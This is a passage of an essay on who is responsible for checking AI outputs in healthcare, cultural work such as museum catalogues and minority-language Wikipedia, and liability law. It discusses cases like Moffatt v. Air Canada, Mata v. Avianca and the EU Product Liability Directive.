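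A doctor on the ward could judge an alert by examining the patient. But no alert appeared for the patients the model missed, and no single doctor saw enough cases to work out the 67% miss rate. The hospital could, because it had everyone's records. Epic, the developer, objected that hospitals need to tune the model before use. That may well be true, but tuning isn't a job for individual ward doctors either.

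Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody has clearly taken on the jobs of buying, testing, monitoring and correcting a clinical system. The law may well apply, but the work does not get done. Making the clinician ultimately responsible can hide the vacuum, because there is then always someone to hold responsible for a failure.

It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she could have found out about the patient in the time she had, and the hospital and developer for how often the tool fails. If she ignores a patient who tells her that the note is wrong, that is her fault. If the hospital gives her eight minutes per patient and never measures the scribe's omissions, it should answer for a missing allergy that most doctors in her position would also have overlooked. (Who would have to pay is a separate matter of malpractice and product liability law.)

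An insurer's reviewer doesn't know the patient, so she can't appeal to that knowledge as the treating doctor can. If anything, the doctor's knowledge of the patient is a reason to give more weight to the doctor's recommendation. A reviewer who disagrees should at least have read the records and be able to say what in them led her to disagree.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

When a patient asks a chatbot about a lump or a new medicine, no professional reviews the answer, so checking it falls to the patient, who is also the person it affects. The company that built the chatbot usually also deploys it. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week.

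The rules described so far mostly do not cover a patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice. Medical boards can discipline a doctor but not a chatbot. OpenAI's usage policy restricts customers who offer tailored medical advice to others, which a patient asking on his own behalf does not do. Device law appears stricter, since the FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. But that definition depends on the maker's intended use, and makers of general chatbots commonly say that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance still deals only with software for professionals.

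Better models may not be enough, because people can get poor results from a model that does well on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

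Part of the problem was that people left out important symptoms and sometimes failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models were from 2024, and a current one would probably ask better questions. The experiment is still a warning against judging a chatbot by its exam results, because patients may not know which symptoms to mention.

Patients can fairly be expected to describe their symptoms honestly and to correct a chatbot that gets their age or medicines wrong, but not to notice that it has overlooked a rare drug interaction. The developer has to test for such errors with ordinary people, and to make the chatbot ask about warning signs and send patients to a doctor when it finds them. A well-tested chatbot may still be much better than nothing for someone who cannot see a doctor for three weeks.

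Some systems do more than advise. In a Utah pilot, AI renews prescriptions, and the state's AI office continued the pilot even though the Utah Medical Licensing Board had called for its suspension. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which 11 organisations signed in July, asks medical boards to oppose such systems until someone has reviewed their legality and safety. The FSMB (2026) had set up a working group in May on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The FSMB's 2024 policy made the doctor ultimately responsible, so the group will have to work out who is responsible when no doctor is involved.

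## Cultural matters: who is competent to review

Medical boards determine who is qualified to check a diagnosis by licensing doctors, but nobody licenses people to approve a museum's description of a sacred object or a translation into a language with few speakers. A museum or newspaper therefore has to ask whether a reviewer could have recognised a mistake in a cultural output, and whether they had any right to approve it, before asking how carefully they checked it.

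Suppose a museum uses an AI system to describe a ceremonial rattle for its online catalogue. The draft covers who made the rattle, when they use it and what they sing, and it all matches an anthropologist's notes from 1910. A careful curator would probably approve it, even though the people who made the rattle teach that song only to initiated members. An accurate account of the song does more harm than a mistaken one would. The draft also calls these people by a name their neighbours once gave them, which the curator doesn't question because all her sources use it.

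A list of forbidden words would not solve the naming problem, because who uses a name, and for what, can matter as much as the name itself. Many Inuit in Canada reject the word "Eskimo" as an outsiders' term. Yet Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit, the capital of Nunavut, calls his own language-learning tool Eskimo AI, as Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*.

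*‘News’ site forces journalists to face future with AI* (2026), an editorial in the northern Canadian newspaper Nunatsiaq News, describes a website that rewrites other outlets' stories under the names of more than 100 AI-generated correspondents. Its Nunavut correspondent, "Leah Qammaniq", has an Inuit-sounding name, a generated portrait and an invented childhood in the North. A reviewer who checked every fact in her articles against the original reporting could miss the problem of her invented identity. The editorial, written by someone who is not Inuk, calls the invention offensive but leaves Inuit readers to decide whether it is deceptive.

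In *Reclaiming the future*, a Spinoff article about Māori and new technology, an interviewee named Shedlock says that the meaning of knowledge shifts unless it is "underwritten by someone in the community" as truthful. He is separating knowledge of a language or culture from the standing to approve a text about it. A university linguist may know a language well enough to correct a text without being entitled to approve it on the speakers' behalf, and an elected leader may be entitled to approve it but unable to read it.

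### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia in two decades. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, people who did not speak the language filled much of the site using machine translation. The results included grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Many of these contributors may well have thought they were helping.

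They could not check the text because they could not read it, and neither could most of the volunteers who watch over Wikipedia's larger editions. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. Radiologists miss errors in images even after years of training to read them. Here, almost any fluent reader could have checked the pages and noticed the worst errors within a sentence or two, but hardly any came to the site.

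A Wikipedia edition with enough active editors can respond to faulty AI translations. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors. The Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language and spent his time finding and deleting nonsense.

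On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, cites the lack of a community to safeguard the language and the risk that machine-made nonsense would misrepresent the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site for trial editions. The committee was probably right, since there was no one to carry out a stricter review rule. It had less evidence of what Greenlanders wanted, and the decision mentions only a "seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland".

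Translation software has improved since the worst pages appeared. In *As AI makes Arctic languages accessible, fears of disinformation rise* (Ellekrog, 2024), Signe Ravn-Højgaard, who directs a Danish think tank on digital infrastructure, says that in the previous few months ChatGPT had begun to translate Greenlandic texts well. Better software should produce less gibberish, but a reader who knows a little Greenlandic and might have caught the old mistakes would probably miss the ones that remain in fluent text.

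The newspaper *Sermitsiaq* was much better placed than Wikipedia to use AI. It has published every article in both Danish and Greenlandic since 1958, and it had a company build it a translation tool. According to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024), the newspaper kept all its translators. It therefore still employs people who can tell when the tool is wrong.

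### How bad text returns as training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so a bad translation posted by a volunteer may become training data. A model trained on enough bad translations into a language will write worse in that language, and other volunteers may post its output.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of AI models for Yiddish, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages that Google used to train its mT5 model. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were Hebrew that software had mistaken for Yiddish. More than half of the documents were therefore of little use for learning how people write Yiddish.

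The study used web addresses to identify pages that seemed to be among many automatic translations of the same site. That method would miss a bad translation pasted into an ordinary page, so the true share is probably higher. The count does not measure how much the bad text damaged any model. The damage is likely to be worst in languages with little else online, because a few thousand bad pages would be a tiny share of the English pages but could be a large share of the Greenlandic ones.

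Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, which makes tools for Indigenous languages in northern Quebec, told Baker that ChatGPT answers questions in Inuktitut with gibberish because it uses Inuit data taken without consent. This explanation is doubtful, since a model could learn a language well from data taken without consent, and scarce or faulty data is a more likely cause. His other complaint, that communities had no choice about the use of their language, does not depend on how well ChatGPT writes Inuktitut.

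### The CARE principles

The best-known attempt to give communities that choice is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A museum that followed FAIR alone would have a reason to put the rattle's song online so that more people could find it.

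The table follows the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* page and applies each principle to the museum's draft.

| Principle | What it asks | For the description of the rattle |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data | Would the catalogue entry be of any use to the people who made the rattle? |
| Authority to control | Others must recognise their rights in the data and respect their authority over it | Can they keep the song out? |
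| Responsibility | People who work with the data must share how its use supports self-determination and collective benefit | Has the museum told them that an AI system is processing the 1910 notes? |
| Ethics | Their rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage | Did anyone consider this before giving the notes to the system? |

Authority to control is the CARE principle that matters most for reviewing outputs. According to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*, it includes letting Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies determine how data represents them, their lands and their knowledge. This applies to names in a catalogue as well as to songs.

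The principles are not law, and a museum can publicly endorse them while still making every decision itself. They also do not specify which body represents a people.

### How Te Hiku Media keeps control

Te Hiku Media, a charitable media and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, has put this kind of authority into practice. It has existed since 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. Kukutai (2024), in *Science*, describes its Māori language tools, which include a pronunciation app and speech-processing software. New Zealand law recognises the language as a taonga, or treasure, belonging to the Māori people.

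Te Hiku builds its models only from material contributed with full consent, and contributors keep ownership, according to The Spinoff. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers, made over more than 30 years. A licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, forbids customers from using the tools for purposes such as discrimination and surveillance.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its writing tool also covers the data customers submit. Whoever submits the data remains its guardian and decides, according to their own customs, whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its service. A general chatbot's terms might let users opt out of such use, but they would not normally give a tribe's customs any role in the decision.

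Such an agreement can include quality checks. In September 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) published conditions for access to recordings in an arrangement involving Te Hiku. The conditions barred anyone from making money from the access, required agreement for any reuse, and called for a review of how well the tools handled dialect and transcribed names no longer in use. Someone who had learned only standard modern Māori would struggle to do that review.

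Te Hiku decides what goes into its models and who may use them, but it does not read every transcript that a customer makes, so somebody competent still has to check the important ones. The licence also binds only people who agree to it to get Te Hiku's data or tools, so it does not cover a company that copies Māori text from public websites.

### Consultation and the right to refuse

Heritage Lab built its Inuktitut translation tool with community members to ensure accuracy. Working with speakers is a good way to find errors, but it does not mean the speakers could have stopped the tool's release.

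A community has authority if the museum must keep the song out of the catalogue until the community agrees. If the museum can note an objection and publish the song anyway, it has only consulted the community. The acting head of the American humanities agency was in much the same position as a community that is only consulted when officials overruled his objections to cancelling grants. A museum that is only consulting may also treat an unanswered email as consent after a month, but if the community has a right to refuse, the museum would have to keep waiting.

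The request also has to come early enough. By the time a community sees a draft label, the museum may already have given the restricted notes to an outside company's system, and the community can't get them back by refusing the label.

A right to refuse should not cover everything written about a community. A journalist investigating how a tribal council spends its money should not need the council's approval, whether or not AI helped write the article. The case for refusal is strongest for restricted knowledge and for text written in a community's name.

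### Disagreement within a community

One objection is that communities disagree among themselves. The Māori writer Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership and relied on licences that are contrary to Māori sovereignty. He proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original. Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a "very Pākehā" (European New Zealander) idea and says that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective. That view is hard to reconcile with letting each contributor keep ownership. If an elder donates a recording that names another family's ancestors, it is unclear whose permission is needed.

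This difficulty is a poor reason for the museum to decide alone, since curators also disagree with one another and museums have procedures for settling their disagreements. The greater danger is that a museum will look for a community member who says yes. To prevent this, the community should choose who reviews, and the museum should record who approved what.

If members still disagree about restricted material, it is usually better to wait, because a museum that publishes a song cannot easily undo it once people have heard it. But waiting favours whoever objects, which is unfair if, say, senior men are using the objection to keep women from telling their own history.

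### Who does the work

A few people may also have to do a great deal of unpaid work. If the museum generates 5,000 descriptions and each takes ten minutes to review, one person would need about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks, to check text that the software could draft in an afternoon. The number of reviewers may also be shrinking. Statistics Canada found that younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017, as Baker notes.

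The museum should pay its reviewers for their time rather than for each approval. It should let them say how many descriptions they can check, and it should generate no more than that. The translators whom Wikipedia's editors restricted were paid, and their articles still contained errors.

Slow review has drawbacks too. The museum's old labels may be worse than the AI drafts, and Anawak sees enormous potential for AI to help people learn Inuktitut. But learners are the least able to notice a mistake, and they may repeat it for years. A language-learning app therefore needs fluent reviewers more than a tool for fluent speakers does.

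### When reviewed text needs no label

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules mostly leave out culture, but Article 50(4) covers some cultural writing. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

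This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss confirms that the amendments postponing the high-risk duties did not delay it. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July.

In its guidelines, the European Commission says human review means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the text's substance. They must at least check the facts. A spell-check, a review by another AI system or a cursory approval is not enough, and the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and should make their identity and contact details easy to find.

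Readers get either a label or someone who is responsible for the text, and a publisher that provides neither risks a heavy fine. That would be clearly better than an anonymous website full of machine translations.

The publisher still decides, at least at first, who has "relevant knowledge". The guidelines give a reviewed AI translation of a human-written article as an example of exempt text, without saying that the reviewer must read both languages. The reviewer surely must, because someone who knows no Greenlandic cannot examine the substance of a Greenlandic text. But a publisher could also try to rely on editorial control, which the guidelines define by the editor's authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. The guidelines do not expressly require that editor to know the subject or the language.

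The rule also doesn't give a community any say. It includes cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate, so it might cover an article about whether to return the rattle but not a routine catalogue entry. Even if it covered the entry, a curator who knew the field could satisfy it by checking the facts, and the museum could then publish the song without a label or the community's permission.

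The EU AI Act's transparency rules would have done little for the Greenlandic Wikipedia, even if Greenland were in the EU. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page explains that the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, an exclusion that would cover most volunteers who paste in an AI translation.

A separate duty in Article 50(2) may help more with training data. Developers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty applies even when a publisher has reviewed the text, so people collecting training text could use the marks to exclude machine translations, including those with no visible label. But text can easily lose its mark when someone edits or retypes it, so a collector working in a small language will still need to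 pay someone who can read the language.

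## Who pays when a reviewed output causes harm

Regulators use fines to enforce most of the rules described so far, but the money doesn't go to the people harmed. Those people usually have to bring a claim to get compensation, and a person's review of the output can help either side.

The claimant can argue one or more of the following: that the reviewer was careless, that the employer must pay for the reviewer's carelessness or its own, or that the developer supplied a defective product. An American Bar Association committee chair told Communications of the ACM that someone harmed by a flawed product made with AI would probably sue the user, the user's company and the AI company together (*Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?*).

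| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How a human check affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Against the reviewer | A duty of care, a breach of it, and loss caused by the breach | Gives the claimant a person to accuse |
| Against the employer, for its staff | Negligence by an employee in the course of their work | Makes this claim possible |
| Against the employer, for its own failings | For example, that it left no time for review, and that this caused the loss | Helps the employer if the check was a real one |
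| Against the developer | A defect (or carelessness), a kind of damage the law covers, and a link between them | Lets the developer argue that the reviewer should have caught the error |

### What a claimant must prove against a reviewer

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts led by a senior judge, published a statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The panel concluded that existing law can largely deal with these harms, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on other technologies.

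A negligence claimant must show duty, breach, causation and loss, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) sets out. The mother whose case note omitted the words "used to" might fail to show duty. In *JD v East Berkshire* (2005), the House of Lords held that doctors investigating suspected child abuse owed the suspected parents no duty of care, because such a duty could conflict with their duty to the child. A court would probably treat a social worker the same way. A patient could show duty much more easily, because a doctor clearly owes her one.

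Whether a reviewer breached their duty of care depends on what a reasonably competent professional would have done. SCL reports that the UKJT considers failing to verify AI outputs to be possible professional negligence. But missing an error isn't always negligent, because most competent colleagues might have missed it too.

People tend to overlook the obstacle of causation. The claimant must show that a proper check would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If careful reviewers catch only a third of errors like this one, a reviewer who never opened the file can reply that opening it would probably have made no difference. A court would consider the particular error as well as the average, but poor detection rates can help even a lazy reviewer avoid liability. The final UKJT statement also discusses "material contribution", according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).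 This doctrine sometimes lets a claimant win by showing that a breach contributed to the harm, without proving that it was decisive.

The mother might do better under UK data protection law, which allows compensation for distress as well as lost money. She would claim against the council for keeping inaccurate data about her and would not have to prove that the social worker was negligent.

### When the employer pays

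An employer is normally liable for negligence by its staff in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, as Pinsent Masons explains. Claimants usually prefer to sue the employer because it is more likely to have money or insurance.

The UKJT says this *vicarious liability* covers staff who use AI but not the AI itself, which isn't a legal person. The claim is therefore weaker when the reviewer has a good excuse. If a social worker with thirty drafts to read did as well as anyone could, no employee was negligent in reading them, so the council isn't vicariously liable for that reading. The mother's lawyer would have to show that the council itself was careless, for example by never comparing the drafts with recordings or by setting an impossible caseload. The evidence for that is in procurement files and staff rotas, which the mother has never seen.

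An organisation keeps some duties even when someone else does the work. A hospital, for instance, may have to ensure that its patients receive careful treatment even when it uses a contractor. Mishcon de Reya notes that the final UKJT statement adds a discussion of these "non-delegable" duties. They could help a patient whose hospital tells them to claim against a software company instead, although the patient would still need to show that someone failed to take enough care.

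Insurance may not cover the claim. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) refers to exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. A large council could pay a judgment from its own funds, but a small charity or a self-employed therapist might not be able to.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot's answer that no employee had checked. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

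Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

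Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another. An organisation therefore can't easily shift responsibility for checking an output to the affected person just by publishing the correct information elsewhere on its site.

This was a small-claims decision about a company's own prices, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UKJT similarly thinks that under English law, businesses can't avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information.

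### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have been stricter with lawyers than with almost any other reviewers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, the lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury, used ChatGPT for research. It produced six fake cases and answered yes when Schwartz asked whether they were real. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, in large part because they stood by the cases after the court had questioned them. The judge said using AI for help was not improper in itself, but lawyers had to ensure their filings were accurate.

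The High Court in London heard two such matters together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The judges told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against the problem, so they did not leave it to individual lawyers alone. In February 2026 an American federal appeals court, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief containing invented quotations. The court indicated that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more candid.

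These penalties punish lawyers but do not compensate their clients. A client who lost a case because of invented citations would have to bring a separate negligence claim and show that the original case was worth something. But breach would be easy to prove, because the duty to verify is clear and a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database in about a minute.

### Why a risk assessment is harder to check

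The database is independent of ChatGPT and gives a definite answer. A case is either there or it isn't. (Whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes longer to establish, because somebody has to read it.)

Nobody can look up the correct risk score for a child. Suppose a tool estimates a 20% chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. If the child isn't removed, the estimate may still have been sound, because four out of five children with an accurate score of 20% would not be removed. The social worker's intervention may also have changed the outcome. A council can test the score by following hundreds of children with similar scores and counting the removals, but a social worker can't test it with one file.

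The social worker can still check that the score is for the right family and that nothing in the file contradicts it, but it would be harsh to blame her for not noticing that a score of 20% should have been 35%.

The legal cases also show the risk of relying on penalties. Lawyers are still filing invented citations years after *Mata* made the risk widely known, even though citations are easy to check and the lawyers are personally penalized. Having firms run every filing through software that looks up the citations would probably prevent more of these errors than another harsh ruling.

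### How much checking is reasonable

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide how much care someone owes in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A precaution is owed if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that checking an output costs £5 of a reviewer's time and has a 0.1% chance of avoiding a £20,000 loss. The expected saving is 0.001 × £20,000 = £20, which is more than £5, so there is a duty to make the check.

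The 0.1% is the chance that the check *prevents* the loss, which depends on how good the reviewer is. For example, 1% of outputs might contain a serious error, a fifth of those errors might lead to the loss, and the reviewer might catch half of them, which gives 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. If she caught only a tenth of the errors, the check would be worth £4, and by this test nobody would be obliged to do it. The check breaks even if she catches 12.5% of them.

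An organisation with bad reviewers owes a different precaution rather than less care. If the office handles 10,000 outputs a year, it can expect £400,000 in losses without any checking. A £20,000 audit that led to a fix for half of the errors would save £200,000. After that fix, checking each output at the original detection rate would still prevent £10 in expected losses for £5 of effort, so the office would owe both the audit and the checks.

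In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the formula to hospitals whose AI detects tumours from patterns that no human can see. He argues that asking a clinician to verify such a finding makes the burden effectively infinite. It may be more accurate to say that looking at the same image again takes little effort but has almost no chance of preventing the loss. A biopsy or a second kind of scan carries a real burden but also has a real chance of helping, so the formula still works for those.

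Htin would give deployers a duty to design the reviewer's job around human limits and to train staff on how the system fails. He proposes that courts presume a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it followed a recognised risk standard. This would spare claimants the nearly impossible task of proving negligence. But a developer could have flawless risk documents even if its tool fails in a noisy living room, so courts would also need to ask for test results.

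The formula has limits. English judges weigh similar factors but don't normally calculate them, and a child's time in care is hard to price. The organisation also pays the £5 while someone else suffers the £20,000 loss, so it has little reason to do the sum honestly unless it expects to pay compensation.

### How a human check can weaken a claim against the developer

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the foundation of modern English negligence law, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that allegedly contained a snail. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when its product reaches them "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". A professional's review of an AI output is an intermediate examination, so the developer can argue that it reasonably expected the professional to find the error before it caused harm.

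Whether human review reduces the developer's liability should depend on whether the reviewer could have found the fault. A radiologist who has the scan can look for the tumour herself. A benefits officer who receives only a score cannot inspect what produced it, just as a shopkeeper cannot inspect a drink in an opaque bottle. Liability should also depend on whether the developer had evidence that reviewers catch such errors, or merely wrote "check all outputs" in the manual.

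The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee. A company may therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring a person to click to approve each output, whether or not that person catches any errors.

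Britain also has product liability law that doesn't require proof of carelessness, but Pinsent Masons notes that it covers physical harm and that it is unclear whether it applies to software. The EU has just settled whether product liability applies to software.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. The directive treats software as a product, whether it is installed or used online, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the developer was careless.

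Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, but some will be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country acts, an injured person there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The new rules cover products that reach the market after the 9 December deadline, though a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

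Suppose a diagnostic tool bought in 2027 misses a stroke, a radiologist agrees with it, and the patient is left disabled. The tool is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One miss doesn't prove a defect, because a tool can be reasonably safe and still miss some strokes. The patient needs to know how often the tool misses strokes and what the developer promised.

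If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the patient proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

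The second item on the list could eventually make the AI Act's design rules matter in compensation cases. A patient might argue that a tool violated Article 14 because nobody could properly oversee it, but that article won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission, such as the radiologist's mistake, does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The patient's own negligence can reduce her compensation. The developer also cannot avoid liability by contract, so a usage policy that makes the reviewer responsible for accuracy doesn't limit the patient's claim.

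The developer can still use the human check to argue that the tool had no defect, because it sold the tool as a second opinion and not as a replacement for the radiologist. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union addressed part of this argument in their recitals, where they state that warnings alone can't make a defective product safe and that foreseeable use includes mistakes by a machine's user who loses concentration. A patient's lawyer could fairly argue that foreseeable use also includes mistakes by a radiologist reading her eightieth scan of the day.

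How the Directive applies to false text is less certain. Its recitals say that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old law, the EU's top court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a false sentence in a medical note is also just information. The better answer is probably that the patient is complaining about software that turns true statements into false ones, but no court has decided this under the new rules.

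### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Individuals, but not organisations, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

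| Harm | Covered by the Directive? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| A missed diagnosis injures a patient | Yes, if the tool was defective | Negligence claim against the hospital |
| A false case note distresses a parent | Only if it causes medically recognised harm | Data protection claim |
| An office wrongly refuses a benefit | No, because the loss is purely financial | Appeal and back payment |
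| An arts organisation loses a grant | No, because it is not a person and the loss is financial | Contract or public law |
| A museum publishes a restricted song | No | Perhaps breach of confidence |

A false sentence in a case note corrupts a record, but the council keeps that record for professional purposes. If a wrongly refused claimant became clinically depressed, she could try to claim for the illness and any earnings she lost because of it. She would have to persuade a court that a benefits tool is unsafe, not just inaccurate, when it refuses people who qualify. Her claim would still not cover the missing benefit itself.

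So the Directive offers most in health and very little in funding or culture. The *AI Liability Directive*, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled some of the gap. It would have helped people suing for fault under national law, which covers more kinds of loss, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume that a party's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and there is no proposed successor, according to Bauer.

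In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the old AI liability proposal to be brought back, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That reply doesn't address compensation, because the Act sets rules for companies but doesn't give people a general right to compensation when companies break them. However, the old proposal would have disappointed many people in the four fields. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI had only given information or advice, on the reasoning that such harm is no harder to trace than any other human mistake. That would rule out many reviewed outputs. A new version would need to cover cases where a person, such as a social worker, approves an AI draft, as well as cases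 where the AI acts alone.

### Whether the developer or the user should pay

Liability also affects how much care people take beforehand. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this mathematically. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option benefits the expert, but if conditions are bad, which has probability *q*, it does greater harm, *H*, to someone else and some damage to the expert's reputation.

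An expert can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is right with probability *a*, the system's accuracy, and is otherwise a coin toss. She can pay to check it, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm. The developer can spend money to raise *a*, but the expert can't see whether it has done so.

If the expert always follows favourable advice without checking, the expected harm is *q* × (1 − *a*)/2 × *H*. Harm occurs only when conditions are bad (probability *q*), the system is hallucinating (1 − *a*), and its coin-flip advice is "go ahead" (1/2). If she checks, only a share 1 − *m* of that expected harm remains.

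In De Chiara and colleagues' model, when the expert (the "operator") is liable, she checks exactly as much as is worthwhile for society. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it pays for none of the harm and can't charge more for accuracy that customers can't see. When the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little, or sometimes too much. The researchers conclude that operator liability can be better only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost. If the system is accurate enough, developer liability is always better.

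With the paper's illustrative numbers (*q* = 0.3, *H* = 20, *m* = 0.8 and a low cost of checking), a liable expert would check only if the AI's accuracy were between about 14% and 89%. Below that range, she would take the safe option whatever the AI advised. Above it, checking would cost more than it saved. These numbers are invented, so a hospital can't use them to find its own thresholds.

Good reviewers can also lead the developer to do less to prevent errors, because it can rely on them to catch those errors. In the same illustration, raising accuracy by one percentage point saves a liable developer 0.03 units of expected compensation if nobody checks, but only 0.006 if the expert does.

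One compromise is to make the expert liable unless she checked, and the developer liable if she did. In the model, this leads to excessive checking because a check also protects the expert from liability. It also requires proof that she checked, and an approval click is poor proof. Sharing the liability gives each side part of the right incentive, but the model can't determine the shares without estimates of how much checking and investment each split would produce.

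The model fits a self-employed professional better than a council. Its expert chooses the tool, pays for the checks and bears the liability. A social worker does none of these, and his employer would normally pay. In his case the "operator" is the council, which decides how much time he has. The model also keeps *m* fixed, although people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. That probably strengthens the case for making developers of accurate systems pay, because the checks would be worth even less than the model assumes.

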